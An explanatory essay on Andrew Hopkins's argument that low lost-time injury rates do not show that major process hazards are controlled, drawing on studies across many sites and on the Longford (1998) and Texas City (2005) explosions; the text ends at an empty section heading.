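# Andrew Hopkins on lost-time injury rates as a misleading gauge of catastrophe risk

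## What a lost-time injury rate counts and whether it predicts disasters

Andrew Hopkins is a sociologist at the Australian National University who studies industrial disasters. He was an expert witness at the Royal Commission into the 1998 explosion at Esso's gas plant at Longford in Victoria, Australia, according to the University of Aberdeen's *Lessons from Longford*, a notice for one of his public lectures. He argues that a low rate of workplace injuries does not show that a plant has its major hazards under control. A major hazard is one that can kill many people or destroy a plant in one event. Hopkins made this argument in a 2000 book on Longford and again in *Failure to Learn* (2008), about the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery. Esso had cut its injury rate almost to zero before the Longford explosion, and the rate at Texas City was a third of the industry average.

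### What goes into the rate

A lost-time injury is a work injury serious enough to keep the person away from work for at least a set period, usually one day or shift. The lost-time injury rate is the number of such injuries per million hours worked:

lost-time injury rate = (number of lost-time injuries × 1,000,000) ÷ hours worked

A plant with 500 employees who each work 2,000 hours a year logs a million hours. If three of them have lost-time injuries that year, the plant's rate is 3 per million hours. Some countries calculate the rate per 200,000 hours instead, about what 100 full-time employees work in a year, which gives the same plant a rate of 0.6. American companies mostly use the broader total recordable incident rate (TRIR), which also counts injuries that need medical treatment but no time off. In *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, Hallowell,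 Quashne and colleagues (2021) describe TRIR as the primary measure of safety performance for nearly 50 years.

The formula gives every lost-time injury the same weight, so a sprained ankle that keeps someone off work for two days counts as much as a crushed hand that keeps someone off for six months. Deaths may not be counted at all. Hopkins (2009) notes in a footnote to *Thinking about process safety indicators* that the US recordable rate excludes them.

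The rate at a single site also varies by chance. If injuries at the plant above occur at random and average three a year, about one year in twenty will pass with no injury and about one in twelve will bring six or more, even if the plant's safety management never changes. Underreporting is another problem. Cooper, in *Take with a large pinch of salt*, cites estimates that workers leave 57 to 80 per cent of incidents unreported, and that companies under-report recordable incidents to the regulator by around half.

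Hopkins's objection is about the kind of hazard that causes the injuries, so it would stand even if every company reported honestly and had enough employees to smooth out random variation in the rate. Personal safety means controlling hazards that hurt individuals and have little to do with the plant's process, such as falls, electrocutions and vehicle accidents. Process safety means controlling hazards that arise from the process itself, typically an escape of toxic or flammable material. Most injuries and deaths come from personal safety hazards, so injury statistics mainly reflect how well an organisation handles those. A corroded pipe or a disabled alarm doesn't raise the rate until it leads to an injury, which never happens at most plants.

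Hopkins's favourite comparison is with airlines. He writes that nobody in that industry would judge how well an airline manages air safety by its lost-time injury rate. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, flight attendants on scheduled airlines had 515 injuries and illnesses involving days away from work per 10,000 full-time workers in 2016, and cargo and freight agents had 747. The rate was 39 for pilots and flight engineers and 92 for all private industry. On the usual scale, flight attendants had roughly 26 cases per million hours and pilots about 2. A good programme on lifting and trolley handling could greatly reduce the cabin crew's rate without changing the chance of a crash.

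The comparison works because everyone can see that a strained back and a crash are different things. In a refinery, the two kinds of hazard share a site, managers and often a safety department, so they are much easier to confuse. The comparison also leaves open the possibility that an airline careless with its baggage handlers is careless with its engines too, in which case the injury rate would carry some information about crashes.

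### Three claims that run together

Discussions of Hopkins tend to mix three claims, and they need different evidence.

- **No assurance:** a low injury rate does not show that a company has its major hazards under control.
- **No relation:** injury rates and the risk of a major accident are unrelated.
- **Distraction:** managing by the injury rate draws attention away from major hazards.

Hopkins's wording most directly supports "no assurance." In the 2009 paper he writes that an organisation assessing its process safety "cannot therefore rely on injury and fatality data" and must develop indicators specific to process hazards. This is a weaker claim than saying that the data carry no information, because data can have some predictive value and still be too unreliable to depend on.

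In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 plants control their major hazards badly. Forty of those plants have low injury rates, as do half of the other 900. The injury rate is then related to process safety, but 40 of the 490 plants with low injury rates still control their major hazards badly. That is about 8 per cent, compared with 10 per cent of all plants. A low injury rate would justify a director in lowering the estimated chance of bad control from 10 per cent to 8, but not in concluding that the plant's major hazards were under control.

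Hopkins also makes the distraction claim himself. In *An AcciMap of the Esso Australia Gas Plant Explosion* (2003), he writes that because Esso emphasised its lost-time injury rate, it "paid insufficient attention to the management of major hazards". On this account, people in an organisation work on what their employer measures and neglect the rest.

The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated Texas City, came close to claiming that injury rates have no relation to catastrophe risk. *Lagging or leading* (Yorio, Haas and colleagues, 2020) quotes the Board's finding that recordable and lost-time rates "do not effectively predict a facility's risk for a catastrophic event". Hopkins's 2009 paper contains nothing as strong, and his argument does not depend on such a claim.

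### Heinrich's triangle

The opposite belief, that small accidents give warning of large ones, goes back to Herbert Heinrich, an American writer on industrial safety. From an analysis of about 50,000 incidents, he concluded that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 incidents with no injury. He first published his diagram of the "foundation of a major injury" in 1929, according to Hollnagel (2015). Safety professionals draw it as a triangle with the major injury at the tip. A later version, based on 1,753,498 reported accidents in 21 industrial groups, gave a ratio of 1 serious injury to 10 minor ones, 30 cases of property damage and 600 near misses. It came with the argument that it was foolish to direct all effort at the few events at the top when the base offered so much more to work on.

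The triangle is hardly controversial as a description, since small accidents do outnumber big ones. It misleads when people read it as a causal chain, in which minor accidents are precursors of major ones and a company that reduces the minor ones will reduce the major ones in proportion. Andrew Hale, a safety researcher whom Hopkins cites on the point, called this a misinterpretation. Hollnagel puts more of the blame on Heinrich, whose text implied that the different outcomes come about in the same way.

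Hale (2002), in *Conditions of occurrence of major and minor accidents*, argues that the belief that minor and major accidents share causes rests on careless reasoning, that the limited research does not support it, and that companies that apply it indiscriminately can seriously misdirect their safety work. Hale accepts that small events can serve as indicators if someone has first worked out how a particular deviation from normal running would develop into a particular major accident. A small gas leak, unlike a fall on the stairs, can lead to a gas explosion. Linda Bellamy's 2015 work on 23,000 serious reportable incidents, as summarised by Yorio and colleagues, similarly indicates that frequent, less severe incidents can reveal the causes of severe ones, but only within the same hazard category.

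British statistics also fit badly with the idea of a fixed ratio of minor to serious injuries. In the 2019 opinion piece *The efficacy of industrial safety science constructs*, Cooper compared national counts from 1986 to 2018. Injuries that kept people off work for more than a few days fell by about 66 per cent, while deaths and serious injuries stayed at around 24,000 a year. If both groups had the same causes, both should have fallen. The data are rough, though, because Britain changed its reporting rules in 1996 and 2012 and companies misclassified many serious injuries as lesser ones. National totals also cannot show whether the sites with fewer minor injuries had fewer serious ones.

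### Studies across many sites

The Longford and Texas City cases are not enough to determine whether injury rates correlate with disasters, since Hopkins chose those plants because they exploded. Testing for a correlation would also require data on plants with good injury records that did not explode, and on plants with bad records, both those that exploded and those that did not.

Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues (2008), in *Linking OII and RMP data*, ran the most direct test. They asked whether everyday safety is a foundation for preventing major accidents, as it would be if both came from one culture of careful management. For 1996 to 2000, they matched the occupational injuries and illnesses that workplaces reported to the US safety regulator with the chemical accidents that facilities holding large stocks of toxic or flammable substances reported to the Environmental Protection Agency.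 The matched data covered 1,086 facilities, 95 of which had a chemical accident that injured someone. At 53 facilities, some of them among those 95, an accident led to a death, an evacuation, an order to shelter indoors, environmental damage or at least $100,000 of property damage.

Before any adjustment, the 53 facilities with the more serious accidents had injury rates 24 per cent lower than the rest, at 2.62 a year per 100 full-time workers against 3.46. Elliott and colleagues attributed this to the mix of industries. Poultry processors have many injuries but hold modest amounts of dangerous chemicals, while petrochemical plants have fewer injuries and hold larger amounts. So the researchers measured each facility's total hazard. For every listed chemical, they divided the largest quantity on site by the legal reporting threshold, took the logarithm to base 2, and added up the results,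 so that doubling the stock of one chemical adds one point. After they adjusted for this, injury rates had no statistically significant relationship with either kind of accident (p = 0.14 for accidents with injuries, p = 0.09 for the others). There was a hint that facilities with more than 10 injuries a year per 100 workers had a higher risk of chemical accidents that hurt people.

The paper concludes that the data gave no support to the idea that a low injury rate is sufficient for a low risk of chemical accidents, and limited support to the idea that it is necessary. This supports Hopkins on "no assurance". It is much weaker evidence for "no relation", because with only 53 facilities in the more serious group, the study could easily have missed a real link of moderate size. The injuries and accidents also come from the same five years, so the analysis cannot test whether one precedes the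 other. Most of the accidents were also far less severe than the one at Texas City. Going by the paper's percentages, only three of the 1,086 facilities had a chemical accident that killed anyone.

The best evidence on the other side comes from American mines. In *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, Yorio and Moore (2018), of the US government's National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, followed 27,446 mines from 2000 to 2012. They tested whether a mine's injuries in one year predicted a death there in the next. In a simple model, each additional injury with lost or restricted days went with 10 per cent higher odds of a fatal year. But big mines have more injuries and more deaths because more people work there. When Yorio and Moore added hours worked and the other types of incident to the model, the increase shrank to 1 per cent and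 was no longer statistically significant. Permanently disabling injuries still predicted deaths, with 37 per cent higher odds for each one, as did reportable events that hurt nobody, with 2 per cent higher odds for each.

The severity of injuries mattered more than the number of injuries. Mines that lost more than 100 days to injuries in a year had 2.7 times the odds of a death the following year compared with mines that lost none, after adjusting for hours worked. Mines that lost between 1 and 16 days had no higher odds than those that lost none. This weakens the case for rewarding managers for reducing a few short absences to zero.

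Yorio and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2020 with an overlapping sample of 24,910 mines from 2006 to 2017. This time, after they controlled for hours worked, injuries with lost or restricted days predicted a later death, but permanently disabling injuries did not. Each extra injury with lost or restricted days raised the odds of a fatal year by 2 per cent, so ten would raise them by about 22 per cent. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020), a companion paper from NIOSH, also concludes, with significant caveats, that less severe incidents can predict deaths a year later. The link is probably real, but small and not very stable. The published equations don't account for the type of mine, so some of the effect may come from differences between, for example, underground coal mines and gravel pits.

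In both mining studies, reportable events without injury did predict later deaths. US law requires mines to report gas ignitions, floods, roof falls and failures of hoisting equipment even when nobody gets hurt. These events are much more closely related to a mine's major hazards than a twisted knee is, so Hale's argument would lead one to expect this result.

Other findings are mixed. In the 2020 report that preceded their article, Hallowell and colleagues analysed 17 years of data and found no discernible association between recordable injury rates and deaths. They also found that recordable injuries occur almost entirely at random, which may partly explain the result, since a measure that is mostly noise will not correlate well with anything. Yorio and colleagues list several studies that found a negative relationship. In construction, pushing low injury numbers towards zero was associated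 with a greater likelihood of deaths. In commercial aviation, more reported incidents were associated with fewer deaths, and most US states with high rates of fatal injury had low rates of non-fatal injury. One explanation they offer is that people under pressure to produce good numbers conceal problems, and risk builds up unnoticed. If so, a very low rate may sometimes be a reason for suspicion.

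Almost all of this evidence concerns deaths, which are a poor proxy for explosions. Yorio and colleagues coded each mine in each year as having had a fatal event or not, so the 2010 explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine, which killed 29 miners, counts the same as an accident in which a reversing truck kills one. Of their 413 fatal mine-years, 392 involved a single death. A model fitted to such data reflects what precedes single deaths. Many of those deaths come from the same personal safety hazards as ordinary injuries, so some link to the injury rate is to be expected. That link could exist even in an industry where injury rates had no connection with explosions.

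Explosions are too rare to run the same test on them. Hopkins makes a related point about individual plants, where catastrophic accidents are too infrequent to show how well a site manages process safety. Elliott and colleagues pooled a thousand facilities over five years and still found only a handful of grave events. It therefore remains unproven whether injury rates are related to catastrophes.

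None of these studies can test the distraction claim, for a different reason. They compare sites by their number of injuries, and didn't measure how hard managers tried to lower the injury rate or what they neglected meanwhile. Evidence of distraction has to come from inside particular companies, from maintenance priorities, incident reports and bonus schemes.

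## The Longford gas explosion of 1998

Esso Australia, a subsidiary of the American oil company Exxon, ran three gas plants at Longford, about 200 kilometres east of Melbourne. The plants processed gas from wells in Bass Strait and were the state of Victoria's only gas supplier. On 25 September 1998 a vessel in the oldest plant, Gas Plant 1, broke open and the escaping gas caught fire. The state government appointed a Royal Commission, the most powerful kind of inquiry it could set up. Hopkins's book on the accident, *Lessons from Longford*, came out the year after the Commission reported.

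### How the explosion happened

Gas Plant 1 used a light oil to separate the heavier hydrocarbons from raw gas. In two towers called absorbers, the oil soaked up these hydrocarbons from chilled gas. Equipment further along heated the oil to drive the hydrocarbons off, and pumps returned the hot oil to the absorbers. On the way back, it passed through heat exchangers, where it warmed the cold oil coming the other way. It also kept the exchangers at a safe temperature, though hardly anyone at the plant knew how important this was.

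The accident began with condensate, a liquid that forms when gas cools, at the bottom of one absorber. The automatic valve that controlled its temperature had given trouble since about March, and by September operators were adjusting a bypass valve by hand instead. On the night of 24 September, an unusually large amount of liquid arrived from offshore. The operators did not keep the condensate warm enough with the bypass valve, so an automatic override restricted its outflow. The level then rose past the top of the gauge, and condensate spilled into the oil stream.

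At about 8.20 a.m. the pumps circulating the warm oil shut down, and operators could not restart them. Cold liquid kept flowing through a heat exchanger called GP905, which normally ran at around 100°C. According to the Victorian Coroner's *Inquest into the deaths of Peter Brubeck Wilson and John Francis Lowery*, which draws heavily on the Commission's report, simulations put the vessel at −48°C about an hour after the pumps stopped. The cold made its steel brittle. Ice formed on the outside, and a neighbouring exchanger began to leak.

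Supervisors decided to shut the plant down at about 11 o'clock. They then tried to stop the leak by warming the leaking exchanger, which meant restarting the flow of warm oil. A pump started at around 12.17, and some of the oil reached GP905. The vessel warmed unevenly, which increased the stress on a weld, and at about 12.25 the weld cracked and the vessel burst. A cloud of vapour drifted 170 metres to a set of gas-fired heaters and ignited.

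The explosion killed Wilson, the most senior person on site that day, and Lowery, a supervisor, and injured eight others. Pipes from the other two plants fed the fire, which burned for two days. Victoria lost its gas supply for about two weeks. AIDR's *Longford, Victoria, September 1998*, an entry in an Australian disaster database, estimates that the accident affected 1.4 million households and 89,000 businesses and cost about A$1.3 billion.

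The judge who later sentenced Esso said that only one man had understood the danger that morning. He was a maintenance fitter who had learned about the hazard in the navy. He saw the ice, told a workmate he was leaving, and cycled away just before the explosion.

### Nearly five years without a lost-time injury

The year before the explosion, Smith (1997) described Esso's safety programme in a conference paper for the Australian petroleum industry. Employees had worked nearly 13 million hours, over almost five years, without a lost-time injury, and contractors had worked more than 3 million. These figures cover the whole company, which had over 1,200 employees on 18 offshore platforms and at two onshore sites, not Longford alone. Smith credits a mindset in which no injury is acceptable, even one that needs only first aid. A Victorian union leader said in a radio interview, quoted by Hearman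 (1999) in *Lessons of the Longford gas explosion*, that boards at Longford displayed the number of days since the last lost-time injury.

This was a real achievement, assuming that staff reported their injuries honestly. If injuries occur at random at a constant average rate of *r* per million hours, the Poisson model gives the chance of a clean record like Esso's:

chance of no injuries in 13 million hours = e^(−13*r*)

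That chance drops to 5 per cent when *r* is about 0.23, so the 95 per cent upper bound on Esso's underlying rate is about 0.23 injuries per million hours. The Australian industry averaged 1.5 in 2006, according to Energy News Bulletin's *APPEA honours safety achievers*. At that rate, a company would expect 19 or 20 injuries in 13 million hours, and its chance of having none would be about 3 in a billion.

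The same five years contained no explosion at Longford either, but that is very weak evidence of safety. Take two invented plants, a dangerous one that explodes on average once in 20 years and a safe one that explodes once in 1,000:

| | Average time between explosions | Chance of five years without one |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plant | 20 years | e^(−5/20) ≈ 0.78 |
| Safe plant | 1,000 years | e^(−5/1,000) ≈ 0.995 |

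An observer who starts by giving each plant an even chance of being the dangerous one would, after seeing one go five years without an explosion, still put the chance that it is the dangerous plant at 44 per cent. It would take about 61 years without an explosion for the evidence to favour the safe plant by 20 to 1, and Gas Plant 1 was 29 years old when it exploded.

Esso's record over the five years therefore showed a great deal about how well it prevented falls and cuts, but almost nothing about how well it prevented explosions. The injury count could have indicated explosion risk only if low injury rates went with low explosion risk, and the studies across many sites give little support for relying on such a link. That is enough to support Hopkins's claim that a low injury rate gives no assurance about the risk of catastrophe.

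### Two paths from the injury rate to the explosion

Hopkins argues that Esso's attention to lost-time injuries helped cause the explosion. He sets out the causes in an AcciMap, a diagram with the physical events at the bottom and, above them, causes in the organisation, the parent company, government and society. An arrow from one box to another means that the second would probably not have happened without the first. Two chains of arrows lead from the focus on lost-time injuries to the explosion, one through maintenance and one through incident reports.

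Esso gave high priority to repairs on equipment it considered critical to safety. Hopkins writes that in practice the people ranking repairs considered whether a breakdown was likely to cause slips, trips and falls, not whether it could endanger the plant. The faulty temperature valve was not a tripping hazard, and by his account it stayed unrepaired for two weeks while operators had to keep working the bypass by hand. *Sit-in at Esso gas plant after worker blamed for explosion* (Marshall, 1999), an article on a socialist news site about evidence to the inquiry, reports that staff submitted a repair order on 15 September and that Esso's priority system scheduled any job not marked as urgent for 15 days later. The plant exploded ten days after the order was submitted.

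On 28 August, four weeks before the accident, Gas Plant 1 lost its warm oil flow, and ice formed on pipes that were normally too hot to touch. This was a precursor event, meaning a failure or near miss that could have led to a major accident if other controls had also failed. It caused no harm because less gas was flowing that day, the heaters stayed on, and the vessels never cooled below about −27°C, the point at which their steel would have turned brittle.

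Nobody filed an incident report. Esso told staff in its safety manual to report every incident "no matter how minor", and its definition of a near miss was wide enough to cover this incident. Hopkins says that in practice staff used the system for events that had caused or could have caused a lost-time injury. The Commissioners also found that staff rarely if ever reported process upsets unless someone was hurt or property was damaged. Hopkins argues that a report would have led to an investigation, then to new procedures and training on the loss of warm oil. Operators with this training, he argues, would not have restarted the oil on 25 September. The Commissioners agreed that a report would, in all probability, have revealed the danger.

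Exxon could have discovered the reporting problem when it audited Esso before the explosion. The auditors examined the reporting system but did not notice that staff left out major process upsets, even shutdowns, and they gave Esso a favourable assessment. Speaking outside the Commission, Hopkins described the general manager's summary of the audit as "basically everything's OK", according to the news agency report *VIC* (Gale, 1999). He explained that people dislike passing on bad news, so it drops out as each level of management summarises for the next.

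### The hazard study that never took place

The auditors also failed to notice that Gas Plant 1 had not had a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. In a HAZOP, a team goes through a plant part by part, imagines everything that could go wrong, and works out how to prevent it. The team uses guide words to direct the search. Esso's included "high level", "low temperatures" and "no flow", which together nearly describe what happened on 25 September. The Commissioners thought it inconceivable that a HAZOP of the plant would have missed the factors behind the accident.

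Esso had carried out HAZOP studies at the other two gas plants. It budgeted for one at Gas Plant 1 every year from 1995 to 1998 but never did it. The delay also weakened a 1994 risk assessment, which had left out process hazards because the HAZOP was supposed to cover them. A schedule change moved the next assessment from 1997 to 1999. Hopkins says that Esso deferred the HAZOP because of its cost. Marshall reports that Esso told the state safety regulator the study would have taken too long and picked up "too many little items". The Commissioners found no satisfactory explanation for the delay.

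Esso's injury prevention programme could not make up for the missing study. One of the tools in Smith's paper was Step Back 5x5, in which workers step back five paces and think for five minutes about what might go wrong. According to Clarke's *Longford Royal Commission into the Explosion and Fire on 25 September 1998*, a summary from the engineering consultancy Det Norske Veritas, a crew carried out a 5x5 review on the morning of the accident. Such a review can work well for hazards like a loose ladder or a slippery floor, but workers who had never learned that a chilled vessel can shatter when hot oil enters it would not discover this by pausing to think.

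### How much the injury focus explains

The "but for" test can show that something was a cause without showing how important it was. Hopkins says that breaking any link in his diagram would probably have averted the accident, and many of those links have nothing to do with injury rates. In 1992, for example, Esso moved its engineers from Longford to Melbourne to cut costs. With no engineers nearby, he argues, operators got used to running the plant with alarms sounding, and nobody was there to warn them against restarting the oil.

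Regulation is another cause. Victoria did not require Esso to submit a safety case for Longford, a document in which a company shows the regulator how it identifies and controls its hazards. The Commissioners thought that preparing one would probably have revealed the danger. Hopkins puts market forces at the top of the diagram and holds them responsible for the maintenance backlog, the removal of the engineers and the deferral of the HAZOP. The Commissioners were more cautious. In a passage quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (1999), they said that cost control may have contributed but that they could not establish a more direct link.

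The parties at the inquiry disagreed about what caused the explosion. Esso blamed its operators and singled out the man at the control panel. The state government blamed Esso alone, and the state's union council stressed the weak regulations. The Commissioners called inadequate training and procedures the "real causes" and described most other causes as contributing factors. Hopkins attributes this choice to their terms of reference, under which they had to decide whether Esso had broken the law. Poor training and missing procedures were the clearest breaches. If he is right, "real" in the Commission's report refers to legal liability and does not mean that the other causes mattered less.

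Operator error does not adequately explain the explosion. The operators did make mistakes, but Esso had never taught them or their supervisors what a loss of warm oil could do. In an interview for IChemE's *The Long View on Longford* (2018), Hopkins said that human error is almost always involved in accidents and that the useful step is to ask why people made the error. The courts convicted Esso of safety offences and fined it A$2 million, then an Australian record, and a judge later found that the operator it had blamed was in no way at fault.

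Hopkins's path through maintenance is much weaker than his other one. The Commission considered Esso's cuts to maintenance staff and its ranking of repair jobs, and found that neither had contributed to the accident, a point Clarke emphasizes. It is also uncertain whether a prompt repair of the valve would have kept the pumps running. The Commissioners concluded that the spilled condensate would not have been a major problem while warm oil kept circulating. They thought that liquid carried over from a column further along had probably stopped the pumps, but they could not work out exactly how it got there. Even if concern about slips and falls put the valve low in the repair queue, Hopkins himself blames cost-cutting for the backlog. A panel operator told the inquiry that jobs once finished within a week could now take months.

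The reporting path has better support, since the Commissioners found both the habit of not reporting process upsets and its consequence. Esso's spokesman dismissed Hopkins's evidence, saying he had relied on transcripts and knew very little about how the plant operated. That objection somewhat weakens his account of the valve but does little to weaken the Commissioners' own finding.

It is unclear whether the focus on injuries caused the poor reporting at Esso. In a later working paper, *A Corporate Dilemma*, Hopkins gives a different reason, fear of legal liability. A former employee said that the company had advised staff not to put anything in an email that someone might later use against it, and recalled being discouraged from logging a near miss. Ignorance of the hazard may have mattered even more. People who saw the loss of warm oil as a production problem had no obvious reason to report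 it as a safety incident, regardless of what their managers measured. Clarke writes that staff either ignored incidents such as the August event or analysed them for their effect on production.

The missing HAZOP would account for that ignorance, and in the same working paper Hopkins calls the omission the basic failure from which all the others followed "in one way or another". He attributes it to cost, not to the injury rate. The company was pursuing zero injuries when it studied the hazards of its other two gas plants, so the goal alone did not prevent serious work on major hazards.

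The injury focus was therefore probably one of several reasons why Esso missed the August warning, and it was not the main cause of the explosion. Longford is some evidence that managing by the injury rate distracts a company from major hazards, but a single accident with this many causes cannot show how strong the effect is. In the 2018 interview, Hopkins said that the accident led many people to recognize that companies must manage process safety separately from personal safety. BP was still not doing so at Texas City in 2005.

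## The Texas City refinery explosion of 2005

BP's refinery at Texas City, near Houston, was the company's largest. On 23 March 2005, after a month of maintenance, operators were restarting a unit that made ingredients for petrol. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours while the valve that should have let it out was closed. The level gauge covered only a five-foot span near the bottom of the tower and was badly calibrated. At 1.04 p.m. the liquid stood at 158 feet, but the control room display showed 7.9 feet.

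The tower overflowed into a pipe at the top, and the weight of the liquid forced open three relief valves. The valves discharged into a drum with a stack open to the air, a 1950s design with no flare to burn off vapour. Liquid shot out of the stack, evaporated as it fell and formed a cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The explosion injured 180 people and killed 15 contract workers in and around temporary trailers. The nearest trailer was 121 feet from the drum. This account comes from the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) in *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). According to Insurance Journal (2012), contractors had just returned to the trailers from a lunch celebrating an excellent injury record.

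### The lessons BP already had

In *Failure to Learn* (2008), Hopkins compares the accident with Longford and argues that BP had access to the relevant lessons but did not act on them. In Human Factors 101's *People can forget to be afraid*, a former British safety inspector explains Hopkins's title by noting that there had been warnings from the wider industry, BP's other plants and the refinery itself.

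BP had a warning from elsewhere in the industry in Longford, which Hopkins's book had described five years earlier. It also had a large fire and two serious upsets at its own Grangemouth refinery in Scotland in 2000. Three BP process safety engineers, one of them the process safety manager at Texas City, published the lessons from Grangemouth in 2004. They warned that traditional measures, such as days lost to injury, are a poor guide to process safety, and they urged companies to develop indicators for major hazards. BP's specialists therefore already accepted Hopkins's argument about injury rates, but the CSB found that a number of managers, including executives, knew little about the lessons of Grangemouth.

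At Texas City, the drum and stack had released flammable material eight times in earlier years. Staff recorded five of these as environmental releases and did not enter the other three in any BP database. They investigated only two of the eight as safety incidents. In the five years before the accident, the liquid in the tower rose above the range of the gauge in more than three-quarters of startups. The control computer stored the readings, but managers did not review them. As with the cold event at Longford, staff did not treat most of these warnings as safety incidents.

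### Two sets of figures

BP did count some events related to its major hazards, most importantly losses of containment, which are unplanned escapes of material from pipes or vessels. It also tracked how many process safety action items the site had closed. These items are repairs and changes called for in audits, hazard studies and investigations.

| Measure | Record before the explosion | Role in the workforce bonus, 2003–04 |
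|---|---|---|
| Recordable injury rate | A third of the industry average; "best ever" in July 2004 | The only safety measure |
| Losses of containment | 399 in 2002, 607 in 2004 | None |
| Process safety action items closed | 95% in 2002, 79% in 2004 | None after BP removed it in 2003 |

Losses of containment rose by 52 per cent, to about 12 a week. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because if such events occur at random and average 400 a year, there will be between 360 and 440 in nearly every year. Better reporting might account for some of the rise, but the site's managers thought that staff were underreporting because they feared the consequences.

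The injury rate improved in 2004, even though three workers died that year. One fell inside a tower, and hot water and steam fatally burned two others when they opened a pipe. BP still paid the whole workforce a bonus for that year's injury rate. Unlike the official US rate, BP's own rate included deaths, according to the CSB, but it counted each one as a single injury. At a site with 1,800 employees, the three deaths would have added only about 0.17 to the annual rate per 100 workers.

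The CSB describes losses of containment as a measure that BP tracked but did not manage. The best evidence that the injury rate contributed to this neglect comes from BP's vice-president for health, safety and environment in refining, who said that senior executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but did not, because injury rates had improved. No evidence from Longford is as direct. Still, the vice-president's account is only one executive's explanation, and it is more comfortable to blame a misleading statistic than a refusal to spend money.

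Cost-cutting was part of the problem. BP set out to cut budgets by 25 per cent in 1999 and by another 25 per cent for 2005, and the refinery's manager won back less than half of the second cut. An internal review in 2002 had traced the poor state of the equipment to a decade of reduced maintenance spending.

Some people at the refinery were worried despite the injury rate. Consultants who surveyed 1,080 employees in late 2004 reported an "exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents", and workers told them that managers worried too much about seat belts. On 15 March 2005, eight days before the explosion, the site's safety plan listed as a key risk that the refinery would probably kill someone within 12 to 18 months. On 17 March, the refinery's manager told supervisors that safety performance so far that year might be the best ever.

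The injury rate probably did more harm among senior managers, who controlled the budget and saw the site mainly through summaries. The 2004 summary for BP's chief executive noted "real advancements" in safety and omitted that year's three major accidents at Texas City. But executives also had other information, as two vice-presidents heard the consultants' main findings in February 2005.

The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, made a similar mistake by concentrating its inspections on sites with high injury rates. After an explosion killed 23 people at a Phillips plant in Texas in 1989, OSHA noted that the petrochemical industry had fewer injuries than the rest of manufacturing and promised to take catastrophe risk into account. Yet from 1995 to March 2005, federal inspectors carried out no planned comprehensive process safety inspections at oil refineries. The CSB criticised this practice,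 writing that injury rates do not effectively predict a facility's risk of catastrophe.

### What the bonuses rewarded

Most of the workforce received a bonus based on the refinery's overall results. "Cost leadership", which Hopkins explains as cost-cutting, accounted for 50 per cent of the bonus and safety for 10 per cent. Senior managers had individual contracts with their superiors, in which health, safety and environment usually counted for less than 20 per cent. The safety measures in these contracts were deaths, days away from work, recordable injuries and vehicle accidents, none of which covered process safety.

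The bonuses put little weight on safety, yet reported injuries fell to a very low level. In *Thinking about process safety indicators*, Hopkins explains this by arguing that a bonus also serves as recognition for doing well, particularly when it follows a review in which a superior congratulates the recipient. The most senior executives make so much from their shares that a safety bonus can hardly matter to them financially, but it can affect their pride and reputation. If he is right, even a small bonus for process safety could change what managers pay attention to.

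This is plausible, but the fall in injuries at Texas City is weak evidence for it. The site also ran a programme in which staff watched people at work and gave them feedback on unsafe acts, making 48,000 observations in 2004. Fear of blame may also have kept some injuries out of the figures.

The action items are better evidence that pay directed people's attention. The site's process safety manager said the closure rate had fallen since BP took it out of the bonus formula. That is close to a before-and-after test of the distraction claim. But budgets and managers were changing in the same years, and some of the earlier items may have been marked closed without the work being done. The CSB found that staff at the refinery often ticked off safety requirements they had not met.

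### Hopkins's correction of the Baker panel

On the CSB's recommendation, BP appointed an outside panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. In its report, the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) warned that time without a process accident "is not necessarily an indication that all is well". It also criticised BP for relying on lagging indicators, which record failures after they occur, instead of leading ones, which measure safety work done in advance.

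Hopkins thinks this second criticism misses the point. The problem with the figures BP relied on, such as days away from work, is that they measure the wrong hazard. Earlier warning of falls and vehicle accidents would not have given BP any more warning of explosions. The panel's main proposal supports him, because the panel wanted BP to adopt a single index of fires, explosions, losses of containment and process-related injuries, all of which are lagging indicators.

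The distinction matters because a company could follow the panel's wording, add leading indicators of personal safety and believe it had fixed the problem. Texas City already had such an indicator, its 48,000 observations, but that programme did not typically look at process safety. Companies can still choose such measures. *The 3-Tier Integrated Technology Risk Model for Occupational Safety and Health* (2026) gives completed safety observations as an example of a leading indicator.

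Hopkins also found that the terms "leading indicator" and "lagging indicator" have no settled meaning. In a 2006 guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, an alarm that fails a routine test counts as a leading indicator under the formal definition but as a lagging one in one of the examples. He thinks an indicator should measure how well the controls on major hazards are working, and he considers its label unimportant.

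### Choosing what to count

Hopkins takes three types of indicator from the British guide, and alarms can illustrate all of them:

- **Type A** measures safety work done, such as the share of alarm tests carried out on schedule.
- **Type B** measures failures found by that work, such as the share of alarms that fail when tested.
- **Type C** measures failures in use, such as the number of alarms that fail when something goes wrong.

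Hopkins prefers type C measures, which count controls that fail in use, because each such failure has brought the plant closer to a major accident. These failures must happen often enough to give a meaningful rate. Explosions at a single refinery are far too rare, but losses of containment may be frequent enough. If they are not, the company should measure the work that keeps its controls in place, moving only as far back from the accident as it must to find something it can count. The choice also depends on scale, because an industry can learn from its annual number of deaths but a single site may go years without any.

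Hopkins gives no minimum number of events, but a handful of leaks a year would be too few, because the count would vary by chance as much as a small plant's injury rate does.

One alarm at Texas City shows why measures of testing can mislead. The drum that overflowed had a high-level alarm triggered by a float. Technicians often tested it by pushing the float with a rod, which can set off the alarm even if the float no longer floats. This float was corroded and had a hole in it, which is probably why the alarm failed on the day of the accident. The alarm could still have passed every test, all on schedule, and so scored perfectly on measures of types A and B.

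The same alarm illustrates a limit of type C. Some controls guard against events so rare that they may not fail in use until the disaster itself. A company has to rely on testing for these controls, so its tests need to imitate the real event.

Hopkins thinks some precursor events, such as the cold event at Longford, are too unusual to track statistically. He thinks a company should investigate such an event the first time it happens, without waiting for a trend.

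### Paying for results

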